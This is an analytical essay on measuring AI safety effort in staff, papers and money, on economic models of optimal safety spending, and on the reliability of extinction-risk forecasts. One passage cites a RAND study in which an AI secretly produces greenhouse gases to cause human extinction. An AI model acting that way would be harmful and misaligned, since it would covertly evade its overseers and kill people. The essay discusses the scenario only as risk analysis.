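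Counting blog posts as well creates other problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on titles. It used company website posts for OpenAI and Anthropic, but an index of papers for DeepMind. Companies choose what to post partly to shape their reputations, so DeepMind's safety share probably reflects how its researchers spend their time more closely than the other two companies' shares do. Comparing the three shares would mostly measure differences in how the companies publicise their work.

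Safety is now a much larger topic at the main machine-learning conferences than the 2% suggests. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards. It classified 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety research, and 8.3% of the 2026 papers, which came from only two of the conferences. The 2026 share is higher than ETO's even though the definition is narrower and puts fairness and ethics in a separate category. The conferences probably attract more research on the newest AI systems, whereas ETO's database covers all kinds of AI research.

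But more safety papers don't necessarily mean more work on the most extreme risks. Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 657 were about interpretability and only nine were about control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. The number for control is low partly because many safety researchers publish in workshops, reports or blog posts instead. An interpretability paper may also help prevent a catastrophe, but counting papers doesn't show whether it does.

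### Money

Estimates of the ratio of capability spending to safety spending range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1. The safety figure is usually between $100 million and $200 million a year, so most of the variation comes from the capability figure.

Lee, in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, uses $0.1–0.2 billion for alignment and $200–600 billion for capabilities, which gives a ratio of between 1,000 to 1 and 6,000 to 1. Lee takes the safety figure from a 2023 overview of funding that McAleese co-wrote, but gives no source for the capability figure. The letter's most prominent ratio, 8,000 to 1, divides the US military budget of about $800 billion by $0.1 billion for AI safety, so it doesn't compare safety effort with capabilities effort. It also mixes one country's budget with a worldwide figure. Using the budget of the US government's own AI Safety Institute, about $10 million, would make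 the ratio 80,000 to 1.

Figures from Epoch AI can reproduce both ends of the usual range. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025. Dividing that by $0.15 billion for safety gives about 107 to 1. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and dividing that by $0.1 billion for safety gives 10,000 to 1.

The safety figure is now far too low because it can't include what companies themselves spend on safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the 6% share from July applied to that $5.93 billion, Anthropic spent about $356 million on computing for safety research. That is more than three times the 2024 worldwide total of just over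 $100 million used in the earlier shortfall calculation, and it covers only six months and excludes salaries.

This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one week to six months, and because the $5.93 billion includes some internal use of Claude that Anthropic may not regard as AI research. Anthropic could publish an exact figure, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that its draft prospectus didn't disclose what it spends on safety research.

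The next table shows how much the ratio depends on its inputs. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic will spend about $18 billion if the second half of the year matches the first. If both use two-thirds of their computing for research, they will spend about $45 billion on research computing. Suppose 6% of that, or $2.7 billion, goes to safety, and everyone else spends $0.15 billion on safety. Applying Anthropic's shares to OpenAI is a guess, and the $0.15 billion figure is old, but these numbers are good enough to compare the methods.

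| What goes into the ratio | Capability | Safety | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: research computing at the two companies, plus safety work elsewhere | $42.3 billion | $2.85 billion | 15 to 1 |
| Capability includes all data-centre investment | $1,000 billion | $2.85 billion | 350 to 1 |
| Safety leaves out the companies' own work | $42.3 billion | $0.15 billion | 280 to 1 |
| Both of these changes | $1,000 billion | $0.15 billion | 6,700 to 1 |
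| Starting point, but a tenth of research computing serves both aims and moves to safety | $37.8 billion | $7.35 billion | 5 to 1 |

The ratio of capability spending to safety spending ranges from 5:1 to 6,700:1, or 3.1 orders of magnitude, although actual spending in the example stays the same. The starting ratio is close to the ratios for staff and research computing. The well-known ratios in the thousands require both a very broad definition of capability spending and a very narrow definition of safety spending.

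Data-centre investment is a poor measure of capability research. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Other companies used much of the rest, for tasks such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements. The leading developers also use part of their computing power to serve customers. Data centres last for years, so dividing their full price by one year of safety spending further exaggerates the ratio of capability to safety spending.

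A measure of how hard society is pushing AI forward may still reasonably include data centres, because they make larger models possible and the revenue from serving customers pays for the next round of research. But safety researchers use data centres too. If leading developers used half of the $1 trillion, put two-thirds of that into research and gave 6% of the research to safety, then $20 billion of the investment would count as safety spending and $313 billion as capability research, which would bring the ratio back to 16 to 1.

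### Whether any of this measures risk removed

Staff, computing, papers and money are inputs, and none measures how much safer people have become. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear.

A few people can have far more effect than their share of headcount would indicate. Mint reports that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. About a dozen people, or 0.3% of a workforce of around 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Conversely, a company could assign hundreds of people to filter rude language out of a chatbot and improve every measure of safety effort without making extinction less likely.

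Lee uses spending as a rough proxy for perceived risk, arguing in the letter that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on its military must believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. If military threats carry an 8% chance of catastrophe by 2100, the implied risk from AI is only 0.001%, far below most forecasters' estimates.

Critics replied that spending should depend on how much an extra dollar helps, not on the size of the danger. One pointed out that armies know how to turn money into defence, while nobody has a comparable list of what to buy for AI safety. Lee answered that uncertainty is a reason to try many ideas, and that a 50% chance that the money works as well as military spending would make it at least half as effective on average. The arithmetic is right, but the critics doubt the 50% figure. They can also accept that the first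 dollars for safety may be valuable while holding that the right budget is far below $800 billion.

Another critic worried that safety funding could speed up AI development. Lee replied that an extra $1 billion for each side would multiply alignment funding several times while raising capability funding by no more than 0.5%. This reply depends on leaving out safety work inside companies. With the starting figures in the table above, an extra $1 billion raises safety spending by 35% and capability spending by 2.4%. Safety still gains much more in proportion, but the advantage is far smaller than Lee suggested.

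Gan models how much risk is removed by spending computing on safety research, which builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received while AI systems become superhuman, and the company spends the freed computing on safety, mostly early on. In the model, the probability of catastrophe then falls by 24 percentage points, from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, the same reallocation lowers it by 11 points, to 14%. Both results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, which nobody has measured.

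One of those assumptions determines whether an effort ratio is the right measure. In Gan's model, progress in safety depends on its share of computing, not on the amount. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. If safety's share was 6% both times, its computing budget rose about fivefold while the effort ratio stayed at 16 to 1. In Gan's model, safety research would have advanced no faster in the second period than in the first. If the amount matters instead, safety research could have advanced much faster, and the effort ratio would not have reflected the change.

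## Working out how much safety effort would be enough

To calculate a shortfall in safety effort, someone has to decide how much would be enough. Economists usually answer that society should keep spending as long as each extra dollar reduces the risk by more than a dollar's worth. Charles Jones applied this rule to extinction by AI and got estimates in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

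### Jones's condition

Jones takes it for granted that people will develop AI. They divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and x lowers the probability δ(x) that it kills everyone. People choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the life that survivors go on to enjoy, and β discounts V because it comes later. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference, so the benefit lost equals the benefit gained:

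u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives x ÷ c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x ÷ c is the same as s ÷ (1 − s). The right-hand side splits into three factors:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

- The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%.
- The risk is the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending.
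- The value of life is what a person's remaining life is worth, measured in years of consumption. American agencies use about $10 million per life, and average consumption is $56,000 a year, so the value is about 180.

Jones tries an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety. This elasticity is low, since 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk only to 0.9999%.

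### The full model

The elasticity and the remaining risk both change as spending rises, so the full model needs a curve that links spending to risk. Jones assumes that part of the risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and that each additional equal amount spent cuts the rest by the same proportion. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the removable part.

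The optimum is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP, which cuts the removable risk from 0.5% to 0.17% and the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimum is so much higher than 1.8% mainly because the elasticity at this level of spending is 0.275, more than 27 times the value in the simple example.

| Change to the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
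| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away, not ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the optimum, as it does in the 80% row, because a smaller sum does most of the job.

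Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs. Raising the maximum risk to 10% lifts the average to 20.7% of GDP and cuts the share of runs with zero optimal spending to 13%.

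The optimum can jump from nothing to a large sum because the first dollar does the most good. If that dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of risk, society should spend nothing. With the other baseline values, this is true of any risk below about 0.24%. At twice that risk, the first dollar removes two dollars' worth, and spending should continue until the return has fallen by about half. Halving the return takes nearly a year's GDP, so the optimum is almost 8% of GDP a year for ten years. After that, each doubling of the risk adds only about 7.5 percentage points (see the rows for 0.5%, 1% and 2%). Two people who put the risk at 1% and 2% would therefore both support spending an enormous sum, but two who put it at 0.2% and 0.5% would disagree about whether to spend anything.

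### A problem with the units

The optimal spending in Jones's March 2025 draft looks too high given the draft's own assumptions. With GDP at $85,000 per person a year, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. If a life is worth $10 million, the resulting 0.33-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $33,000 per person, about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years of consumption as a single step, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 of these ten-year steps. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the risk by ten, so each published result for a ten-year period applies to a risk ten times as high as the one stated.

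| Optimal share of GDP per year | Risk, as published | Risk, with all ten years of spending counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Below 0.24% | Below 2.4% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

With the correction, the best response to a 1% risk is to spend nothing, unless spending is more effective than the baseline assumes. The optimum would also be zero in about four-fifths of the main simulations. The figure in the simple example falls from 1.8% to about 0.18% of income a year. But the case for spending is still strong for anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, since the corrected optimum at that risk is 8.3% of GDP. The jump still occurs, but at a risk of 2.4% instead of 0.24%.

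Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Celia Ford's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) describes the broader worry that AI companies are hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them. Jones wrote the draft about a year before the move, and anyone can check its equations, so the new job is little reason to discount it.

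### From a share of GDP to a shortfall

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). The next table divides that sum, and two others, by four estimates of current safety spending. The lowest estimate is the worldwide figure for 2024, and the next is a rough figure for Anthropic alone. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 6% of that non-customer spending went to safety, the total would be about $1 billion a year. The last two are the earlier estimates for two leading companies plus outside work, the first excluding projects that serve both safety and capability and the second including them.

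| Current spending per year | Enough = 0.18% of GDP ($56 billion) | Enough = 1% ($310 billion) | Enough = 8.1% ($2.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 560 | 3,100 | 25,000 |
| $1 billion | 56 | 310 | 2,500 |
| $2.85 billion | 20 | 110 | 880 |
| $7.35 billion | 8 | 42 | 340 |

The shortfall ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 25,000, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about current spending accounts for slightly more of this range than uncertainty about the optimum, even though companies could simply report what they spend. The range would be wider if the table included the runs in which the best amount is zero, because in those runs society is already spending too much.

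The 3,100 in the top row is close to the lower end of Impatient_Longtermist's range of 3,000 to 15,000. The upper end comes from taking 8% of GDP to be $1.5 trillion, but 8% was about $2.3 trillion at the time. With the corrected figure, the post's method gives 23,000, close to the 25,000 in the table. With the other three spending estimates, a target of 1% of GDP gives a shortfall in the tens or hundreds.

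### What a dollar of safety work removes

A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post asked how much each dollar would reduce risk. Jones chose a number for this without data: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. It is the weakest input in the calculation because nobody has measured how much risk any amount of safety work removes.

Nobody can directly measure how much safety work lowers the risk of extinction. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay for the charity evaluator SoGive, points out that a randomised trial would require several copies of the world, some with the safety work and some without. Researchers could run trials on intermediate results, for instance by comparing people who barely got into a training fellowship with people who barely missed out, but they would still have to guess how much an extra safety researcher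 lowers the risk.

The essay makes such a guess for the whole field. It assumes that the AI safety community has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. It puts the community at 300 to 10,000 people, who have worked an average of three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. On these figures, removing 0.01 percentage points of risk costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million. The highest estimate is about 700 times the lowest, and SoGive thought that several inputs could lie outside the essay's ranges.

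A simplified version of Jones's model shows how much this matters. Suppose that money can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, with returns that fall off in the way Jones assumes. Removing 0.01 percentage points saves 34,000 of 340 million Americans in expectation, which is worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. If the first 0.01 points cost k, the best total to spend is

50 × k × ln($340 billion ÷ k)

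The next table spreads this total over ten years. Its first three rows use the essay's estimates as the cost of the first 0.01 points, although those estimates are averages for past work.

| Cost of the first 0.01 percentage points | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| $1.8 million | $0.1 billion |
| $27 million | $1.3 billion |
| $1.25 billion | $35 billion |
| $125 billion | $625 billion |
| $340 billion or more | Nothing |

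If safety work is as cheap as the essay's lowest figure, the world was already spending about the right amount in 2024. If it is a thousand times more expensive than the essay's highest figure, society should spend nothing on it. The optimal budget is enormous only between these extremes, where safety work is expensive but still worth buying. A funder who becomes more optimistic about safety research may therefore have to conclude that the field needs less money, and current spending can be thousands of times too low only if safety work is fairly ineffective.

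Every sum in the table also depends on the figure of half a percentage point, and would be ten times larger if money could remove ten times as much risk at the same initial price.

### The price of a guarantee

Growiec and Prettner ask what people would pay to remove the risk completely, which avoids the question of effectiveness. They compare two futures in which AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. In one, humanity faces a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In the other, people are safe but permanently give up a fixed share of their yearly consumption. The willingness to pay is the share that makes the two futures equally good.

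They calculate it for a planner with a risk aversion of 1, which makes the benefit of consumption its logarithm. For an immediate extinction risk p, growth rate g, discount rate ρ and starting consumption C (in multiples of subsistence), the method reduces to

willingness to pay = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ ρ))

With a 10% risk and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. If consumption starts at 50 times subsistence, instead of the roughly 47,000 times that the published results imply, the figure falls only to 75%. With a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of delayed extinction, the planner would still give up at least 10% in every case tested.

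These figures are less surprising given the assumed growth. Someone who gives up 87.5% of consumption keeps an eighth of it. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay in getting rich in return for certain survival. Without such growth, the same sacrifice would leave people permanently poor.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", and cite spending of about $50 million in 2020. Their calculation shows only that a guarantee of survival would be worth far more than that, and no such guarantee is available. If another $100 billion would reduce a 10% risk to 9.99%, that sum should be compared with what people would pay for that small reduction. The essay on funding thresholds illustrates the distinction with headphones. Its author would pay $6,000 for a good pair if there were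 no alternative, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so nobody should budget $6,000 for them.

The choice of planner also affects the answer. The 0.28% limit assumes a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5. At that level, people would pay almost everything to avoid extinction, but would usually prefer not to build the technology at all.

### Whether money is what safety work lacks

Even if safety work is worth funding, there may not be enough researchers or computing to do it. A budget of $310 billion a year would be about seven times the $45 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together might spend on research computing in 2026. At $500,000 per researcher, including computing, it would pay for 620,000 people, compared with the 1,100 that McAleese counted in 2025. Jones's model doesn't include this limit. In the model, the first $310 billion is the most effective, whether it is spent over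 one year or ten.

The commenter who asked about risk reduction per dollar also feared that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing. Many people who work on AI risk already accuse others in the field of increasing it. The essay on thresholds gives a possible example, since people who worried about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.02 points, a fifth of what its supporters hope for. If harm were even slightly more likely than benefit, the programme would raise the expected risk. Jones's model doesn't allow for spending that does harm.

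One reply is that "spending" on safety can include lost income as well as grants. Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Most of that was lost economic activity, not purchases of safety. Society could likewise "spend" 1% of GDP on AI safety by accepting slower AI progress and forgoing that much income. This would require no new researchers, but governments or companies would have to agree to slow down.

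For this reason, some people think time is the scarcer resource. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing development would increase the total safety effort by giving researchers more time to work with advanced systems. It favours slowing down late, because the AI systems available by then could do more of the safety research. It also suggests that the US government could require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. The publication rule would discourage companies from relabelling capability work as safety research, because they would pay the full cost of the work and share the benefit with competitors.

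Slowing AI development is hard because each company has a reason to keep going. Gilson reports that Jones sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory expects the others to race whatever it does, and so reasons that it may as well join them if it is safer than they are. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international institutions like those for nuclear weapons. More money for research wouldn't resolve the dilemma by itself, but it could help by paying for auditors and for ways to verify that everyone is keeping to an agreement.

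### Moving computing power instead of money

Gan's model includes both time and safety research. With computing split as before (50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers), which Gan calls full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The probability of catastrophe is

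P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the total danger over the period. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39, and halving H would reduce it to 50%.

Extra computing for safety has diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning needs no computing set aside for safety, for example learning from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing used for safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only a fifth.

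Gan first holds the shares of computing constant. If customers' share drops from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises to 14.8%, customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, with the same loss to customers, lowers the probability to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%, as reported earlier. The best schedule gives safety more than a third of all computing at the start and returns it to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Early work helps because knowledge gained sooner protects people for longer, and customers lose less from a cut made when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

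Most of the inputs are assumptions or choices.

| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, over 18 months | The AI Futures Project, which gave both figures only "for the sake of example" |
| 25% in the milder case | Gan's lower case |
| A 12-month pause would cut 75% to 40% | The AI Futures Project's example for a system of risk limits, which Gan treats as a pause |
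| Starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed, with some support from Anthropic's figures |
| Half of safety learning needs no computing | Assumed |
| Danger ends when the period ends | Assumed |
| Customers give up 11.5% of services | Gan's choice of budget |
| 51% and 14% | Calculated from the rest |

The third row matters most for the return on safety work, because Gan sets the speed of safety research so that a year's pause cuts the risk to 40%. The model's finding that more safety research is very effective depends heavily on that judgement. The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends after 18 months. In a variant where it continues, a fixed reallocation with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

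The extra computing can also come from capability research. This slows progress and gives safety knowledge longer to build up. Gan finds that it adds less than one percentage point to the best result when customers give up 11.5% of services, but can add nine or more when they give up 69%. Capability research is the better source if it already takes more than about 64% of computing, as it may at Anthropic. But if people learn nothing about safety in the meantime, slower research raises the risk in the model, because people spend more months exposed to dangerous systems.

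### Where a funder would stop

Gan takes the safety budget as given, so the model can help decide how to use the budget but not how large it should be. If customers bear the whole burden of the extra safety work, giving up 11.5% of services reduces the probability of catastrophe to 51%, giving up 34.5% reduces it to 36%, and giving up 69.1% reduces it to 30%. The first step removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk for each 1% of services given up, and the last removes only 0.2. A regulator could find a stopping point by putting a price on both the risk and the services, but the model measures services with an index and has no prices.

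| Model | What it takes as given | How it treats the return on safety effort | Does it give a stopping point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | AI arrives, income doesn't depend on safety spending, and the danger comes once | An assumed curve | Yes, when the next dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of risk |
| Growiec and Prettner | Rapid growth under AI and complete removal of the risk | Leaves it out | No, only a maximum price |
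| Gan | Growth in computing, the initial danger and the budget | Fitted to a guess about a pause | No, the regulator chooses the budget |

Of the three, only Jones's model can be used to work out when a funder should stop spending, and the answer depends on whose lives count and what else the money could do. If a life is valued at $10 million and only Americans count, society should pay up to $340 billion to remove 0.01 percentage points of risk. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. A funder who could support those charities instead, and who counts everyone now alive, should stop at about $4 billion, since 0.01% of eight billion people is 800,000 lives. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing governments, which use the $10 million figure for their other safety rules. The two limits differ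 by a factor of 85, but both are right for the decisions they apply to.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* proposes a stricter test for philanthropists who have already decided to work on existential risk. If they have $3 billion to $15 billion and the total risk is 7% to 30%, they could afford to eliminate all of it at about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points, so they should eagerly fund anything cheaper. Its upper limit comes from a hypothetical project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes a risk of 100%. That project would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 points, and the essay advises rejecting anything more expensive.

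With these limits, a funder can judge one project at a time without knowing the ideal total, but still needs an estimate of what each project achieves. Such estimates are easy to get wrong, as an error in the essay shows. It cites an illustrative project from the research group Rethink Priorities that would spend $8 billion to $20 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 points. The correct figure is $133 million to $333 million. At the essay's figure, the project would clearly be worth funding, but the correct figure is at least 25 times the eager-funding threshold.

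## Judging which figures can be defended

The inputs to all three ratios are partly guesswork, and people draw different lessons from that. Some would keep probabilities of extinction out of public policy, while others think a government can't avoid relying on one, even if it never states it. Some want developers to show that the risk is low, and others look for measures worth taking at almost any of the published estimates.

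### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case against the numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using the forecasts to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes those people an explanation and a number without a method doesn't provide one. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

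An inductive estimate comes from past cases. Insurers predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change the answer by 20%, a difference they can accept. Political events are harder to classify. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI has even less precedent. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

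A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model of how the event would happen. We have such a model for asteroid impacts, which is unusual. Scientists can extrapolate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers assume that AGI would need about as much computing as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate whether people could control AGI.

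That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. The reasons participants gave in writing were mostly speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

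Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster came out ahead under the Brier score, and about 100 million under the logarithmic score, another common rule.

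The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely, and the penalty is infinite for anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters have an incentive to answer at the high end of their range. This is the weakest part of their argument because, as they note themselves, the scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean of the values they consider possible. If those values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, the mean is 1.4% and the median is 0.3%. Reporting the higher figure isn't a bias, because the mean is the right one for calculating expected losses.

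### What a refusal to estimate hides

Forecasting researchers disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the essay's title suggests. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, thinks that even events as surprising as the Arab Spring belong to wider classes of events with usable base rates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They also support forecasts of AI milestones. They agree with a Metaculus forecast that gives a 96% chance that AI will match people in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science before 2040. However, they think we can learn little from exam results about AI's effects on the world.

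It makes sense to judge the parts of an estimate separately. Forecasters can build a track record on when capable systems will arrive, which covers the beginning of a chain like Carlsmith's. They have no such record on alignment difficulty or disempowerment, so figures for those two steps are harder to defend. Those steps accounted for 5.2 of the 6.3 orders of magnitude between Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates.

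The main reply to those who refuse to name a probability is that a government must still decide whether to act, and that decision depends on how large it thinks the risk is. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would reduce the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its current level. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth its cost when the risk is above about 0.03%. An official who accepts those assumptions but rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower. If the official doesn't state a probability, the decision still depends on one, but nobody else can challenge it.

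Narayanan and Kapoor make judgements of this kind themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which requires comparing the risk with and without restrictions. A reader objected that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident about that comparison either. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a cut-off near 0.015%.

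But Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry about what people do with the numbers. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so a guess with almost no evidence behind it can decide the question. Such a guess can also decide whether the research programme looks worth funding, since it returns a third of its cost if the risk is 0.01% and 34 times its cost if the risk is 1%. They cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different responses, because one may have much better evidence behind it or leave less room for reasonable people to disagree. An official should therefore state the probability, but shouldn't base a costly restriction on it unless they can explain where it came from.

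*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment, argues for examining each route to disaster instead of debating the total risk. It discusses a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though such a war could kill billions. The study found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The two critics ask why an AI that could commandeer enough industry to do that couldn't also make more warheads. They want people to judge AI by plausible catastrophes instead of extinction. Catastrophes are easier to study, but using them would require a different limit.

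### Who has to prove what

If developers have to prove that their systems are safe, as Russell proposes, nobody else needs an exact estimate of the risk. A regulator can refuse permission simply because the evidence is missing. On this view, a wide range of estimates is a reason for caution because it shows how little anyone knows.

Companies once accepted part of this burden voluntarily. Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel includes Russell and others who were already worried about advanced AI, so its grades are not neutral, but the changes to the promises are on record. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has also criticised Anthropic for abandoning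 its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that anyone who wants the state to restrict AI must justify the probability behind the restriction. They therefore examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why they might underestimate it. When evidence is missing, Russell's rule keeps a new system switched off, while theirs lets the company switch it on. Better forecasts would help only if they were good enough to satisfy one of the two rules.

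A burden of proof also needs a standard that someone could meet. A developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a disaster to show by testing alone that a system's annual risk is below one in 100 million. A theoretical argument is also unlikely to show this, because even a small chance of a serious flaw in the argument could push the total risk above the limit. In practice, Russell's standard would ban superintelligent systems for the foreseeable future. People who want a ban should argue for one openly instead of presenting it as a test that a careful company could pass.

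### Measures that make sense at most estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Many people who are far more worried about AI would support such policies too. The next table extends the research programme example to three invented measures. It counts only American lives, at $10 million each.

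| Measure | Cost | Share of extinction risk removed | Worth the cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | $1 billion | 1% | 0.003% |
| Research programme | $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| Pause in AI development | $3 trillion | 10% | 0.9% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% both justify the audits and the research. Only the experts' figure justifies the pause, and Thorstad's 0.00002% justifies none of the three. A disagreement about probability matters only for measures whose break-even point lies between the two estimates, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight can agree on a good deal of policy.

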